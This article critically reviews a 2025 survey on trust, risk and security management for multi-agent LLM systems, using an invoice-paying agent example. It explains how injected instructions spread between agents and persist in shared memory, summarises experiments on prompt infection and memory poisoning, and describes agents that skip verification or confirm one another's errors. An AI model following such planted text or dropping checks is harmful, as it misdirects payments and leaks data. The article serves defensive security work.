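# TRiSM for Agentic AI: The 2025 Review of Trust, Risk and Security Management in Multi-Agent LLM Systems

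## What the review is and where its framework comes from

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on governing and securing software in which several AI language models work together on a task. TRiSM stands for Trust, Risk and Security Management. Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, uses the name for a set of practices for governing AI inside organisations. Gartner first described those practices in terms of AI models. The review applies them to groups of models that plan, use tools and pass work to one another.

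Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ranjan Sapkota and Manoj Karkee of Cornell University, and Christos Emmanouilidis of the University of Groningen wrote the review. They posted a first version in June 2025 and kept revising it until December. The peer-reviewed journal *AI Open* then published it as *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2026), a 25-page article in the journal's seventh volume. The review contains a list of threats, five groups of controls, two proposed metrics and a research agenda. Raza and colleagues call it a "conceptual survey and synthesis". They ran no experiments and built no system, so what they report about which controls work is based on the literature they read.

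### A system of agents that pays invoices

An agent is a language model that plans, calls tools and acts over several steps toward a goal. The model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal, a description of its role and a list of the tools it may use. When the model writes a command in the right format, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

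Suppose a company pays its suppliers with three such agents. A reader agent opens each incoming invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account. A planner agent decides which invoices to pay. A payment agent orders the transfers through the bank's software interface. An orchestrator assigns subtasks to the agents and passes results between them, starting with the reader agent when an invoice arrives. All three agents also read from and write to a shared memory, which persists between steps or sessions. It holds the extracted invoices, the list of known suppliers and notes on past payments.

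The payment agent receives an instruction from the planner and an entry in the shared memory, but not the invoice itself. If the reader agent has copied the wrong account number, or a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the invoice's text, the payment agent's input may still look normal. An entry added to the memory in March can still affect a payment in June. This is roughly why Raza and colleagues think that older safety frameworks, which assumed more predictable software, do not cover such systems.

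The review reserves the term "agentic AI" for multi-agent systems built on large language models (LLMs), with autonomous planning, tool use, memory and "emergent reasoning", whether or not a human supervises. The invoice system meets this definition, but many systems that other people call agentic don't, such as a coding assistant that works alone through a long task. The review doesn't apply the definition very strictly, since its table of seventeen representative frameworks includes AutoGPT, which runs one model in a loop, and Voyager, a single agent that plays Minecraft. Some of the literature it draws on therefore concerns single agents, and readers have to judge case by case whether that work applies to multi-agent systems.

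### Gartner's framework, older and newer

TRiSM began as advice to companies. Litan, in *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, gives Gartner's older definition; Avivah Litan is the Gartner analyst most closely associated with the idea. On that definition TRiSM is a framework that supports the governance of AI models along with their trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and privacy. This is a list of things to want, and almost any control on an AI system would serve one of them. Litan's list of what the framework contains is more useful:

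- explainability, meaning ways for people to understand why a model produced its output;
- model operations, or ModelOps, which covers managing a model from testing through deployment and monitoring to retirement;
- privacy;
- resistance to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that somebody designs to make a model misbehave.

These are the four pillars that later writers repeat, usually with the broader "application security" in place of attack resistance.

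Gartner has since rearranged the scheme in *Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk and Security Management* (Litan, Goss and colleagues, February 2025). A summary of the guide, Gartner's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, describes four layers of technical capabilities and classes the top two as new to AI. The top layer, AI governance, works offline and involves keeping an inventory of the AI a company uses and checking it against policy. The second, AI runtime inspection and enforcement, monitors live interactions and can intervene. The third, information governance, determines how a company classifies its data and who may see it, and the fourth is the infrastructure on which everything runs. The lower two layers also serve ordinary software.

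Gartner's public material gives different numbers. Its *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists five "technology functions" because it adds traditional protection, the security products that are not specific to AI. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, also counts five layers, while Gartner's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025) still listed four in November. The only difference seems to be whether ordinary IT security is counted separately.

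| Account | Parts |
|---|---|
| Litan, older version | Explainability; model operations; privacy; resistance to adversarial attacks |
| Gartner, since 2025 | AI governance; runtime inspection and enforcement; information governance; infrastructure and stack |
| Raza and colleagues | Explainability; ModelOps; application security; model privacy; governance |

Raza and colleagues added governance to the older version. The preprint's abstract still refers to "four key pillars" but names five, and the journal version's abstract omits the number. *Trust, Risk, and Security in Agentic AI*, a short survey presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, uses the same pillars and gives their number as five.

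The choice of the older version matters somewhat. Its five pillars mostly name properties and practices that a company wants for its models, while the newer layers specify where the controls sit in a company's systems. Suppose the invoice company wants to inspect every transfer just before the payment agent's call reaches the bank, and to block any transfer to an account the company has never paid before. Gartner's newer scheme calls this runtime enforcement and gives it a layer almost to itself. Among the five pillars, it could go under application security or governance, and Raza and colleagues discuss live monitoring under both, so they haven't left the control out. But a bad decision by the planner does no harm until the payment agent carries it out, so a scheme that gives the moment of action its own place arguably suits agents better than the one the review adapts.

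The citations suggest where the review got the older version of the framework. For their list of pillars, Raza and colleagues cite a December 2024 blog post by the vendor Akira AI and a 2024 journal review of TRiSM by Habbal and colleagues. Elsewhere they rely on an IBM explainer and a position paper by the company CharliAI. They cite Gartner itself once, through a web article by Litan, as the framework's origin. The newer layers seem to have been available to them, since Securiti's *What is AI TRiSM*, another vendor page in their bibliography, describes those layers, with AI governance at the top.

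A vendor's page is a reasonable source for what a commercial framework contains, but a poor one for judging whether the framework suits systems of agents, because the vendor sells products under the same headings. Raza and colleagues match each pillar to laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but otherwise give little argument for using these five pillars rather than some other division.

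### How the authors gathered the literature

Raza and colleagues searched six digital libraries: IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink, arXiv, ScienceDirect and Google Scholar. The search covered January 2022 to May 2025, and they added some older works for background. A paper matched if it contained at least one of twelve terms for agents and at least one of twenty-one terms for trust and related concepts. Both lists are broad enough that "swarm intelligence" with "robustness" would match, as would "agent-based modeling" with "risk", which must bring in many papers from economics and epidemiology. They shortlisted 250 papers after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 180 after reading the full texts.

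Four reviewers also independently rated each paper low, medium or high on whether it stated its objectives clearly, documented its methods well enough for others to reproduce them, contributed something relevant to the governance of agentic AI, and engaged in substance with trust, risk, security, explainability or privacy. They settled disagreements by discussion. The review excluded a paper only if it scored low on more than two of these four criteria, and sometimes kept even those papers for context. This was not a high bar, since a paper with vague objectives and irreproducible methods could stay in if it was on topic.

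The first version, from June 2025, reports the same totals but describes the search differently. The search starts in January 2020, two people instead of four rate the papers, and the team shortlists 250 papers from the 150 it retrieved, which is impossible. Later versions remove this contradiction by omitting the number of papers retrieved. They also shorten the search period by two years and double the number of raters, yet the totals stay at exactly 250 and 180. There may be an innocent explanation, since hardly anyone was writing about LLM agents before 2022. The shorter period may therefore not have excluded any papers, and the 150 may be a slip. But the method section doesn't explain the changes, and without the number retrieved, readers can't tell how strict the screening was.

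A reader also cannot identify the 180 studies from the bibliography. Before the December revision, it had 200 entries, and well over fifty of those were works from before 2022, vendor pages, software repositories, laws or a Wikipedia article. Fewer than 150 entries could therefore be studies that meet the review's own date limits.

By comparison, *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, by Metin, Karaca and colleagues, covers only 30 papers, all peer-reviewed. They searched three databases on a stated date and followed PRISMA, a reporting standard under which reviewers count the records they find and drop at each stage. Another team could repeat that search and compare results. Raza and colleagues write that they "systematically searched" the libraries, but they claim only that best practice in systematic reviews informed their method as a whole. It seems fairest to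 treat their work as a broad narrative review based on a structured search. Such a review can show that somebody has proposed a given control or described a given attack, but it is weak evidence for how common a problem is or which way the literature leans overall.

The introduction is also loose about sources. In mid-2025 it opened with claims that the market for AI agents would grow from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $7.6 billion in 2025, and that over 70% of companies' AI deployments would involve "multi-agent or action-based systems" by the middle of 2025. These figures come from web pages by Warmly and Lyzr AI, two companies that sell AI agents. The September 2025 revision removed the figures from the opening, and none of the threats or controls in the review depend on them.

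### The claim to be first

Raza and colleagues say they propose "the first TRiSM framework for Agentic AI systems". Their main support is a table that compares their review with ten earlier surveys. By their ratings, none of the ten addresses explainability, and only one touches on governance over a system's life cycle. Three explicitly address adversarial threats, and a fourth does so in part. Four partly cover TRiSM itself, and the other six don't cover it. Raza and colleagues give their own review full marks in every column.

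The review defines the table's columns itself, and the result in the TRiSM column is close to predetermined. TRiSM is Gartner's label, so a survey that covers the same ground under other names will struggle to get full credit. The choice of surveys for the rows matters more. Most of the ten are about how agents communicate and collaborate, or about uses such as medicine and creative work, so their thin coverage of security is unsurprising. The review's bibliography includes closer rivals that the table omits, among them *AI Agents Under Threat*, a survey of security problems by Deng and colleagues, and the February 2025 guide to threats against agents and their mitigations by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. The table also omits the review of TRiSM by Habbal and colleagues.

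For the pillars, Raza and colleagues cite the Akira AI blog post *Building Trust with AI TRiSM: Managing Risks in the Era of Agentic AI*, which appeared six months before the first version of their review. A vendor's blog post is not a research review, and theirs may well be the first academic review to sort the literature on multi-agent LLM systems under Gartner's headings. Being the first to use those headings would not show how much of the content is new. Elsewhere in the preprint they are more careful, writing only that "few existing surveys" examine these systems through trust, risk and security. They called both the risk taxonomy and the two metrics "novel" in the preprint's abstract, but the word no longer appears in the abstract in *AI Open*.

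## The threats the review lists and the cases behind them

The review's risk taxonomy, about three pages long, lists six threats, sorts risks into four classes, and illustrates both with short cases, most of them under the heading "Real-World Examples". The threats are mostly plausible, and other researchers have demonstrated some of them in experiments. The cases are much weaker evidence. Raza and colleagues cite a research paper for six of them, but none of the cited papers reports the incident it is cited for.

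### Six threats and four classes

The first of the four classes is adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates an agent. The second is data leakage, in which sensitive information reaches people or systems that shouldn't have it. The third, "agent collusion and mode collapse", covers agents that reinforce one another's errors or settle together on a poor solution. The word "collusion" is a little misleading, since the agents need not intend to cooperate against anyone. The last class, emergent behaviours, covers unpredictable behaviour that arises when agents, memory and tools interact.

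Raza and colleagues list the six threats before the classes and don't map one list onto the other. The mapping in the last column below follows from their definitions.

| Threat | What it covers | Classes it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy abuse | Agents with wide authority misread an objective or carry out a harmful plan | Adversarial attacks; emergent behaviours |
| Persistent memory | Injected text stays in memory and spreads through the shared store | Adversarial attacks; data leakage |
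| Agent orchestration | A compromised orchestrator misassigns tasks or misroutes information | Adversarial attacks; data leakage |
| Goal misalignment and exposure | Developers scope a goal badly, or outsiders extract it | Data leakage; emergent behaviours |
| Tool misuse | Agents use outside tools in ways that cost money, overload services or break the law | Adversarial attacks; emergent behaviours |
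| Collusion or drift | Agents reinforce one another's outputs or drift into competition | Agent collusion; emergent behaviours |

The entries overlap because the list mixes causes (attacks), points of entry (shared memory) and outcomes (leaks), and a single event can easily involve all three.

Suppose a fraudster hides text in an invoice, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and requesting confidential supplier details. The reader agent stores the new account number in the shared memory. The planner finds that the invoice matches the memory and approves the payment. The payment agent then sends the fraudster the money and some of the details. This is an adversarial attack because the fraudster planted the text, data leakage because confidential details were sent out, and agent collusion because the planner confirmed the reader's mistake. If the planner had also begun skipping a check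 on familiar suppliers, the event could count as emergent behaviours too. From the other list, it would fit persistent memory, tool misuse and autonomy abuse.

This hardly matters to a reader who just wants to know what can go wrong, but it matters more to a company that counts incidents by class, because the totals will depend on who classifies them. Recording the cause, the entry point and the harm separately would avoid most of this problem, and the review's terms would fit such a record fairly well.

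Raza and colleagues warn in the review's introduction about spoofing and impersonation, in which an attacker steals an agent's credentials or poses as a trusted agent, but neither list includes this threat. Their later account of adversarial attacks covers prompt injections, gradient-based attacks (which use a model's internal mathematics to find inputs that fool it) and "engineered reasoning traps", but not attacks on identity. If a system's payment agent follows instructions from its planner, an attacker posing as the planner seems like one of the first threats to worry about.

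Raza and colleagues call autonomy abuse the "foremost threat" but give no evidence for the ranking. OWASP, the security non-profit, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models, as *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes. The two categories overlap, since the review's definition of autonomy abuse includes agents misled by manipulated inputs. But OWASP's choice is more useful to a security team because it focuses on the text that a system takes in from outside, whereas autonomy abuse could be almost anything an agent does wrong.

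### How an instruction passes from agent to agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a chain of agents, an injected instruction can spread from one agent to the next. The first agent reads a document with a hidden instruction, follows it, and repeats the instruction or a version of it in its output. The orchestrator passes that output to a second agent, which receives it as a message from another agent, the kind of text it is supposed to act on. Eventually the instruction reaches an agent with a useful tool, such as access to a bank or a database, without the attacker needing direct access to that agent.

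In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) measured how well this works. They simulated an application in which the first agent read emails, PDFs or web pages, and later agents with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer refined the result. They made 360 test pairs by combining user requests with hostile instructions for scams, manipulated content and malicious links. They also tried data theft, which was harder and required at least three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write code that sent the data out. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

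Lee and Tiwari compared an instruction that made each agent copy it to the next with one that didn't copy itself. When all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying version did better in most of the three simpler attacks, by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. For data theft, it did better with three agents, but as the number of agents grew, the non-copying version did better by an average of 8.48%. They attributed this to the extra work of copying the instruction, which each agent had to do on top of its part in the theft.

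When agents saw only part of their predecessors' messages, the self-copying attack still worked, but about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass on the instruction broke the chain. The version that didn't copy itself rarely spread beyond two agents.

Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-3.5, the weaker model, resisted infection better overall than GPT-4o. They also report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, but these percentages come from an analysis of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of the failed attacks rather than of all attacks. If so, GPT-3.5 often avoided infection by accident, because it garbled the instruction or did nothing. GPT-4o was better at recognising an attack, but also better at carrying one out once it had been fooled.

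The data-theft experiment is better evidence for data leakage than anything the review offers under that heading. Raza and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that accidentally shares financial data, and a leak of sensitive tokens from AutoGPT's memory. For the leak, they cite a security firm's write-up of hacking AutoGPT and a vendor's e-book. Since AutoGPT is a single agent, even a well-documented leak from it would show little about how data escapes when agents pass it to one another.

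The two models Lee and Tiwari tested are now old, so their results shouldn't be read as current success rates. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* gives more recent figures from tests of 14 attack routes on a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. Injection succeeded 31.2% of the time without added protection and 4.2% with four defences in place. The first rate is high for a system that can spend money, but it comes from a single system and combines 14 routes, any of which could have a much higher or lower rate.

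### How a bad entry outlasts its session

An injected instruction normally disappears when the task ends and the software clears the agents' inputs, but it can survive in persistent memory. An agent might write a false or hostile statement to memory before the session ends. Days later, while handling an unrelated request, the memory software retrieves the statement and adds it to an agent's input. The agent treats it like any other background fact and acts on it. Deleting the fraudulent invoice then would not help, because the wrong account number is already in the list of known suppliers.

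The review's example of memory poisoning is a customer-support system with several agents. One agent talks to customers and saves sarcastic feedback in a persistent store. A second agent uses the store to improve the system's replies, and the replies take on an inappropriate tone. Raza and colleagues cite Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023), but *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* is about a single chatbot, BlenderBot 2, that keeps notes about the people it talks to.

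Atkins and colleagues tested whether a person with brief access to the chatbot could plant false statements that it would repeat to a later user. The chatbot mostly saved personal details, and it ignored nearly all of the pandemic rumours when they were entered alone. When the team combined 15 false claims with 10 personal remarks, the chatbot stored the false claim in 114 of the 150 combinations. Over 12,890 generated conversations, it was 328% more likely to state the misinformation as fact when its memory contained it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in that chatbot, but the study did not involve a support system, sarcastic feedback or a second agent.

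A second experiment by Lee and Tiwari shows how memory can affect the spread of an infected prompt through a group. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents who talked in random pairs, and gave one agent an infected prompt at the start. Each agent had its own memory, from which the software retrieved the three entries that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency. When the prompt also manipulated the importance score, it reached all agents by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, and by turn 6.3 in a town of 20. For 50 agents, the reported proportions work out to roughly 11 turns. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. In this simulation, at least, the spread depended more on whether agents retrieved the prompt from memory than on which agents talked to each other.

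Raza and colleagues also describe "system prompt drift". A system prompt is the text that tells an agent its role and goals. In their account, agents built with tools such as LangGraph or BabyAGI kept adding unchecked memories to this text until they began to pursue goals nobody had given them. For this they cite *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well models find a fact in a long input. The models were given 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which answered a question, and the position of that document varied. They did best when it was near the beginning or the end. In the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no documents.

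These experiments suggest that a growing input can make a model miss something, which is loosely related to drift. But they don't involve agents that rewrite their own prompts, and a system prompt usually comes at the very start of the input, where the models did well. The finding therefore does little to explain drift.

### Agents that confirm one another's errors

Several checks catch more errors than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose an agent misses a wrong account number one time in ten. Three agents checking independently would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three compare the number with the same shared memory, and the wrong number is already there, they will miss it every time. Each agent will also take the previous agent's approval as further confirmation. Raza and colleagues call this collusive failure. An outside check, such as a call to the supplier,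 would stop it.

The review's example comes from ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. According to the review, an error in a shared planning module led to a faulty design, and the planner, coder and tester approved one another's work because they had no external source of truth. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) report no such session in *ChatDev*. Their system also had a kind of outside check, since it tried to run each program during the testing phase and the agents used the error messages to repair it.

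It was a narrow check, because running a program shows whether it starts, not whether it does what the customer wanted. Between the end of code completion and the end of testing, the share of programs that ran rose from 74% to 88%, but the share without placeholders, which are gaps in the code that somebody still has to fill, fell from 62.5% to 56%. This fits the general worry that agents fail to criticise one another, since the agents often agreed that a program was finished when it wasn't, though Qian and colleagues don't present it that way.

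The same experiments also suggest that adding agents doesn't simply add errors. GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent, was tested with the same underlying model, and only 36% of its programs ran. ChatDev benefited in part from a rule that its agents ask for missing details before they answer. Without that rule, the share of programs free of placeholders dropped to 47%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats ChatDev as a partial remedy for errors that cascade through a chain of programming steps, while the TRiSM review presents it in nearly the opposite way.

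Raza and colleagues cite ChatDev for a second incident, a "role-swapping attack" in which adversaries exploited the agents' dependence on one another. Qian and colleagues mention two things with similar names, neither of which involves an attacker. "Role flipping" is one of several problems that can derail a long conversation between models, and they wrote the agents' prompts to prevent it. "Role reversal" is their term for the rule about asking for details, under which the assistant briefly takes the instructor's part.

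### Behaviour that nobody planned

Emergent behaviours are the hardest class to define, because nearly any surprising failure could go into it until somebody finds the cause, after which it might belong under memory or tool misuse. Raza and colleagues give examples of agents that skip verification to save time or suppress information that contradicts them. In the invoice system, the planner might see from its notes that payments to a certain supplier always go through, and stop requesting verification. No one told it to do this, and a test of the planner with an empty memory wouldn't reveal it.

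The review gives two "notable examples". In the first, agents overlooked subtle discrepancies in audio authentication signals. Raza and colleagues cite no source for it. In the second, agents on a blockchain bypassed the consensus protocol (the procedure by which computers sharing a ledger agree on its contents) to speed up transactions. For this they cite *AI Agents Meet Blockchain* (2025), a survey by Karim and colleagues. The survey discusses agents that support consensus. For example, it describes BlockAgents, a system that scores each agent's contribution to a joint task so that the others can identify malicious participants. None of the survey's case studies, which include an investment fund and an automated social-media influencer, involves agents evading consensus.

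Of the cases in the review, the robot swarm departs furthest from its cited source. Raza and colleagues describe a simulated swarm that crowded together and left its task unfinished after one agent received a misleading assumption about its surroundings. They cite *LLM2Swarm*, by Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024), who connected simulated robots to GPT-4o and had them work out whether a field contained more crops or more weeds. The researchers planted faults to see whether the robots would notice. When they disabled the wheels, the robots reported a problem with movement or sensors. When one robot could sense only weeds, the others noticed the discrepancy and suggested investigating it. The robots also asked for human help after detecting an injured person.

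These were short demonstrations, and Strobel and colleagues say more systematic tests are needed. They also ask whether a user, or even another robot, could reprogram a robot through prompt injection. It is therefore reasonable to study how misleading one robot could make a swarm fail, although their robots mostly caught the faults.

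## The five pillars and what their controls can do

Raza and colleagues list dozens of controls under their five pillars. The fraudulent invoice from the earlier example makes it easier to judge how much each one helps. Its hidden text planted a false account number in the shared memory, and the agents then sent the fraudster both the money and some confidential supplier details. Against this fraud, the pillars could do roughly the following:

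| Pillar | Before the money leaves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Little, unless somebody reads the agents' reasoning as they work | Trace the payment back to the invoice |
| ModelOps | Expose the weakness in tests before release | Restore earlier prompts and settings |
| Application security | Remove the hidden text, or deny agents the actions it calls for | Flag similar transfers |
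| Model privacy | Keep confidential details away from agents that don't need them | Limit how much old data there is to steal |
| Governance | Hold the payment until a person has called the supplier | Establish who approved it |

### Stopping the hidden instruction

Most prevention comes from application security. Its simplest control is a filter that scans incoming text for instructions and removes them before an agent reads it. A filter may well catch the request for confidential details, but the false bank details are harder because an honest supplier that has changed banks would write much the same sentence.

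It is safer to limit what an agent can do after it has read the text. Raza and colleagues recommend two designs for this. In the "Plan-Then-Execute" design, an agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and nothing it reads later can add a step. The request for supplier details then fails, because the plan has no step for sending them. But the false account number can still get through, since paying the account on the invoice was already in the plan. An "Action-Selector" agent can only choose from a predefined list of actions. If the only payment action is "pay this supplier at the account on file", the agent can't enter a new number. However, staff must then update the file by hand whenever a supplier really does change banks.

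Least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the access its task requires, protects that file. The reader agent extracts data from invoices, so it doesn't need permission to edit the list of known suppliers. Sandboxing means running tools in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. It would help against malicious code but does little here, because the payment agent needs access to the bank.

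Raza and colleagues also want agents to authenticate themselves, which would make it harder for an attacker to pose as the planner. "Traceable identity" is more prominent in the companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, where it is one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

In the six-agent test in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, 4.2% of injections still succeeded against four such defences used together. That rate is low for a single attempt, but a fraudster can send many invoices. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeded would be 1 − 0.958^50, or about 88%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent: a company that catches one may block the sender. But it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on filters alone to protect its bank account.

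ModelOps gives the company another chance to find the problem earlier. The company keeps numbered versions of each agent's model and prompt, and runs a simulation with all the agents before it releases a change. Testers can put fake invoices with hidden instructions into the simulation. They need to test the whole system because the reader agent, tested alone, would seem to work correctly when it copied the account number exactly as written. If a release goes wrong, the company can roll back to the previous version. This restores the old prompts, but the bank won't return the money, and the false number stays in the shared memory unless the company keeps versions of that too.

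Raza and colleagues also describe "guardian agents", which learn normal behaviour, watch for deviations and filter out sensitive data, and "operator agents", which block forbidden actions as they happen. They present this as an idea under discussion and report no test of it. If a guardian reads the invoice, the hidden text may fool it as well. A guardian that sees only the proposed transfer and the supplier's payment history is harder to fool, but it cannot distinguish fraud from an honest change of bank, so it can only usefully refer the transfer to a person.

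### Explaining the payment afterwards

When the supplier complains that it never received its money, the company may look for the cause in its reasoning logs, which store each agent's written reasoning and the messages between agents. The planner's entry might read "account matches supplier record, approve". This is accurate, but the company can't tell from it how the wrong number got into the record.

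The text may also not reflect what determined the model's decision. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning is often plausible but unchecked. One remedy they describe is layered chain-of-thought, in which a reasoning agent answers one small question at a time and other agents check each answer against a structured database or ask a person. This would catch many mistakes, but if the checkers use the poisoned supplier list as their reference, they will confirm the wrong account. The logs may also be getting less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

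*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between stories that rationalise an outcome and explanations that give testable evidence of why an agent acted as it did. Raza and colleagues suggest an "explainer agent", a language model that turns logs into a readable account. Such an agent could easily produce a rationalisation, and it would also have to read the fraudster's hidden text, which is in the logs.

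An explanation is easier to test when it points to something outside the model. Raza and colleagues describe a mental-health diagnosis system in which one agent interviews the patient and another links their statements to criteria in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. A clinician can check whether the patient made the statement and whether the criterion fits. The review reports that step-by-step reasoning made the system seem fairer and more reliable to people, but that is not evidence that the diagnoses were right.

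For the invoice, decision provenance would probably be the most useful record. It links each action to the agents, inputs and earlier decisions that led to it. An investigator could start from the transfer and trace it back through the payment agent's command, the planner's approval, the entry in the shared memory and the reader agent's output to the invoice. The software around the agents can record all these links, so the record doesn't depend on a model's description of its own reasoning. But it doesn't show which of an agent's inputs caused its action.

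To find that out, the company can change something and run the case again. Raza and colleagues suggest removing or changing one agent's contribution and observing how the joint result changes. The company could also delete the hidden sentence from the invoice and leave every agent in place. If the money then goes to the right account in all 20 runs, but to the wrong one in most runs with the sentence restored, the sentence is very likely the cause. A single run of each would prove little, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

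Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, uses such removals to give each agent a share of the credit for a result. Suppose agents A and B always succeed at a task when they work together, A alone succeeds 40% of the time, B alone succeeds 20% of the time, and the task always fails without them. If A joins first, it raises the success rate from 0 to 0.4. If A joins after B, it raises the rate from 0.2 to 1.0, a gain of 0.8. A's share is the average of these two gains, 0.6. B adds 0.2 when it joins first and 0.6 when it joins after A, so its share is 0.4. The two shares add up to the joint success rate of 1.0.

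With more agents, the calculation averages over every order in which they could join, which requires the success rate of every possible subset. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, so at 20 runs per subset, explaining one kind of result takes 20,480 runs of the system. SHAP, a widely used tool that Raza and colleagues propose extending to agents, estimates such shares without trying every combination.

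Shapley shares also can't show which agent made the mistake in the invoice system. No payment happens unless all three agents take part, so every smaller group scores zero and each agent's share of the fraudulent payment is exactly one third. Shapley shares are more informative for agents that can partly replace one another than for agents in a chain. A better test for a chain would be to replace one agent with a careful person and see whether the fraud still succeeds.

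### Protecting data that agents have to read

The privacy pillar contains several techniques that solve quite different problems. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person or company from a published result. Let M be a procedure that computes a result with some random noise, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one supplier's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

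Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can depend on any one record. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a supplier can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. With ε = 1, the maximum is about 2.72.

Suppose an agent asks how many suppliers have overdue invoices, and the true answer is 40. The standard method adds random noise whose average size is 1/ε, so the answer is typically off by about 10 with ε = 0.1 and by about 1 with ε = 1. If the agent asks 100 times and the noise is fresh each time, it can remove most of the noise by averaging the answers. The epsilons add up, so 100 questions at 0.1 guarantee only ε = 10, where the factor is above 22,000 and the protection is almost worthless. A company therefore has to keep a running total, and Raza and colleagues include a ledger for this "privacy budget" among the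 evidence it should hold. In a multi-agent system, the ledger must cover all the agents together, since they can pool their answers.

Differential privacy suits statistics and model training. It doesn't help the payment agent, which needs the exact account number, because adding noise would make the number wrong.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three companies want to know how much they pay a supplier in total. Each splits its own amount into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. These sums add up to the total, but no company has seen another's amount. Far more elaborate versions of this method can let a company run a language model on its prompt without revealing the prompt to the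 model's provider.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single provider compute directly on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, decrypt the data only inside an isolated part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot see into. A cryptographic check lets the customer confirm which program is running there.

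Enclaves, multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can all work with the actual record, but at very different speeds. Raza and colleagues write that PUMA, a system for multi-party computation, can evaluate a model with 7 billion parameters "within minutes", which they regard as reasonable. That figure seems to be for a single token, roughly a word fragment. At two minutes a token, a payment instruction of 100 tokens would take over three hours. They also describe encrypted inference with performance "comparable to plaintext models", although elsewhere they call homomorphic encryption computationally expensive. Both statements can be true if "performance" means accuracy rather than speed. For an agent that must read real invoices all day, an enclave is the most practical of the three.

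None of these techniques would have stopped the leak in the example, though. They protect data from the provider, the other companies or the owner of the machine, whereas the fraudster got the details by deceiving an agent that had permission to read them.

Data minimisation would have been more effective. The payment agent needs only an amount and an account number. If it has no access to contracts and discounts, it cannot send them to anybody. Raza and colleagues also recommend giving stored memories expiry dates, which improves security as well. If unverified entries expire after 30 days, a false account number stored in March can't misdirect a payment in June.

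### Logging everything and keeping little

The explainability and governance pillars are in tension with the privacy pillar. Raza and colleagues want companies to record prompts, plans, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timestamps for audits, in append-only, tamper-evident storage. Al-Refai and colleagues also call for tamper-evident logs. But Raza and colleagues also want memory that expires, redaction of sensitive content and support for data deletion requests.

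Suppose the supplier is a sole trader who works from home. Her name, address and bank account are personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The text of her invoice goes into the reader agent's prompt, and parts of it reappear in that agent's output, the planner's prompt and the payment agent's prompt. A complete log therefore holds several copies of her data. Deleting her entry from the shared memory leaves those copies in place, and removing them would break the property that makes the log trustworthy.

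Raza and colleagues say investigators should be able to audit interactions "without exposing private data", but don't work out how to meet both demands. One common solution is to encrypt each supplier's text with a separate key before it enters the log. To delete the data, the company destroys the key. The log stays intact as proof that an agent processed a certain document at a certain time, but nobody can read the document.

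The drawback is that nobody can read the hidden instruction either. The company therefore has to decide how long to keep the keys, and it would be sensible to keep them at least as long as a supplier normally takes to complain about a missing payment. The GDPR allows companies to keep data that another law requires them to keep, such as accounting records. This applies much more clearly to the invoice than to every prompt in which an agent quoted it.

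### Rules in code and people who approve

Governance assigns responsibility for what the agents do, and part of it can run as software. Raza and colleagues recommend "policy-as-code", rules that the orchestrator checks before it allows an action. In the invoice system, a rule could hold any payment to an account the company has not paid before until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

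The rule is ordinary code, so text hidden in an invoice cannot override it. But if it looks up past payments in the shared memory, an agent that has followed the fraudster's instruction may already have written a false history there. The bank's own records would be a safer source.

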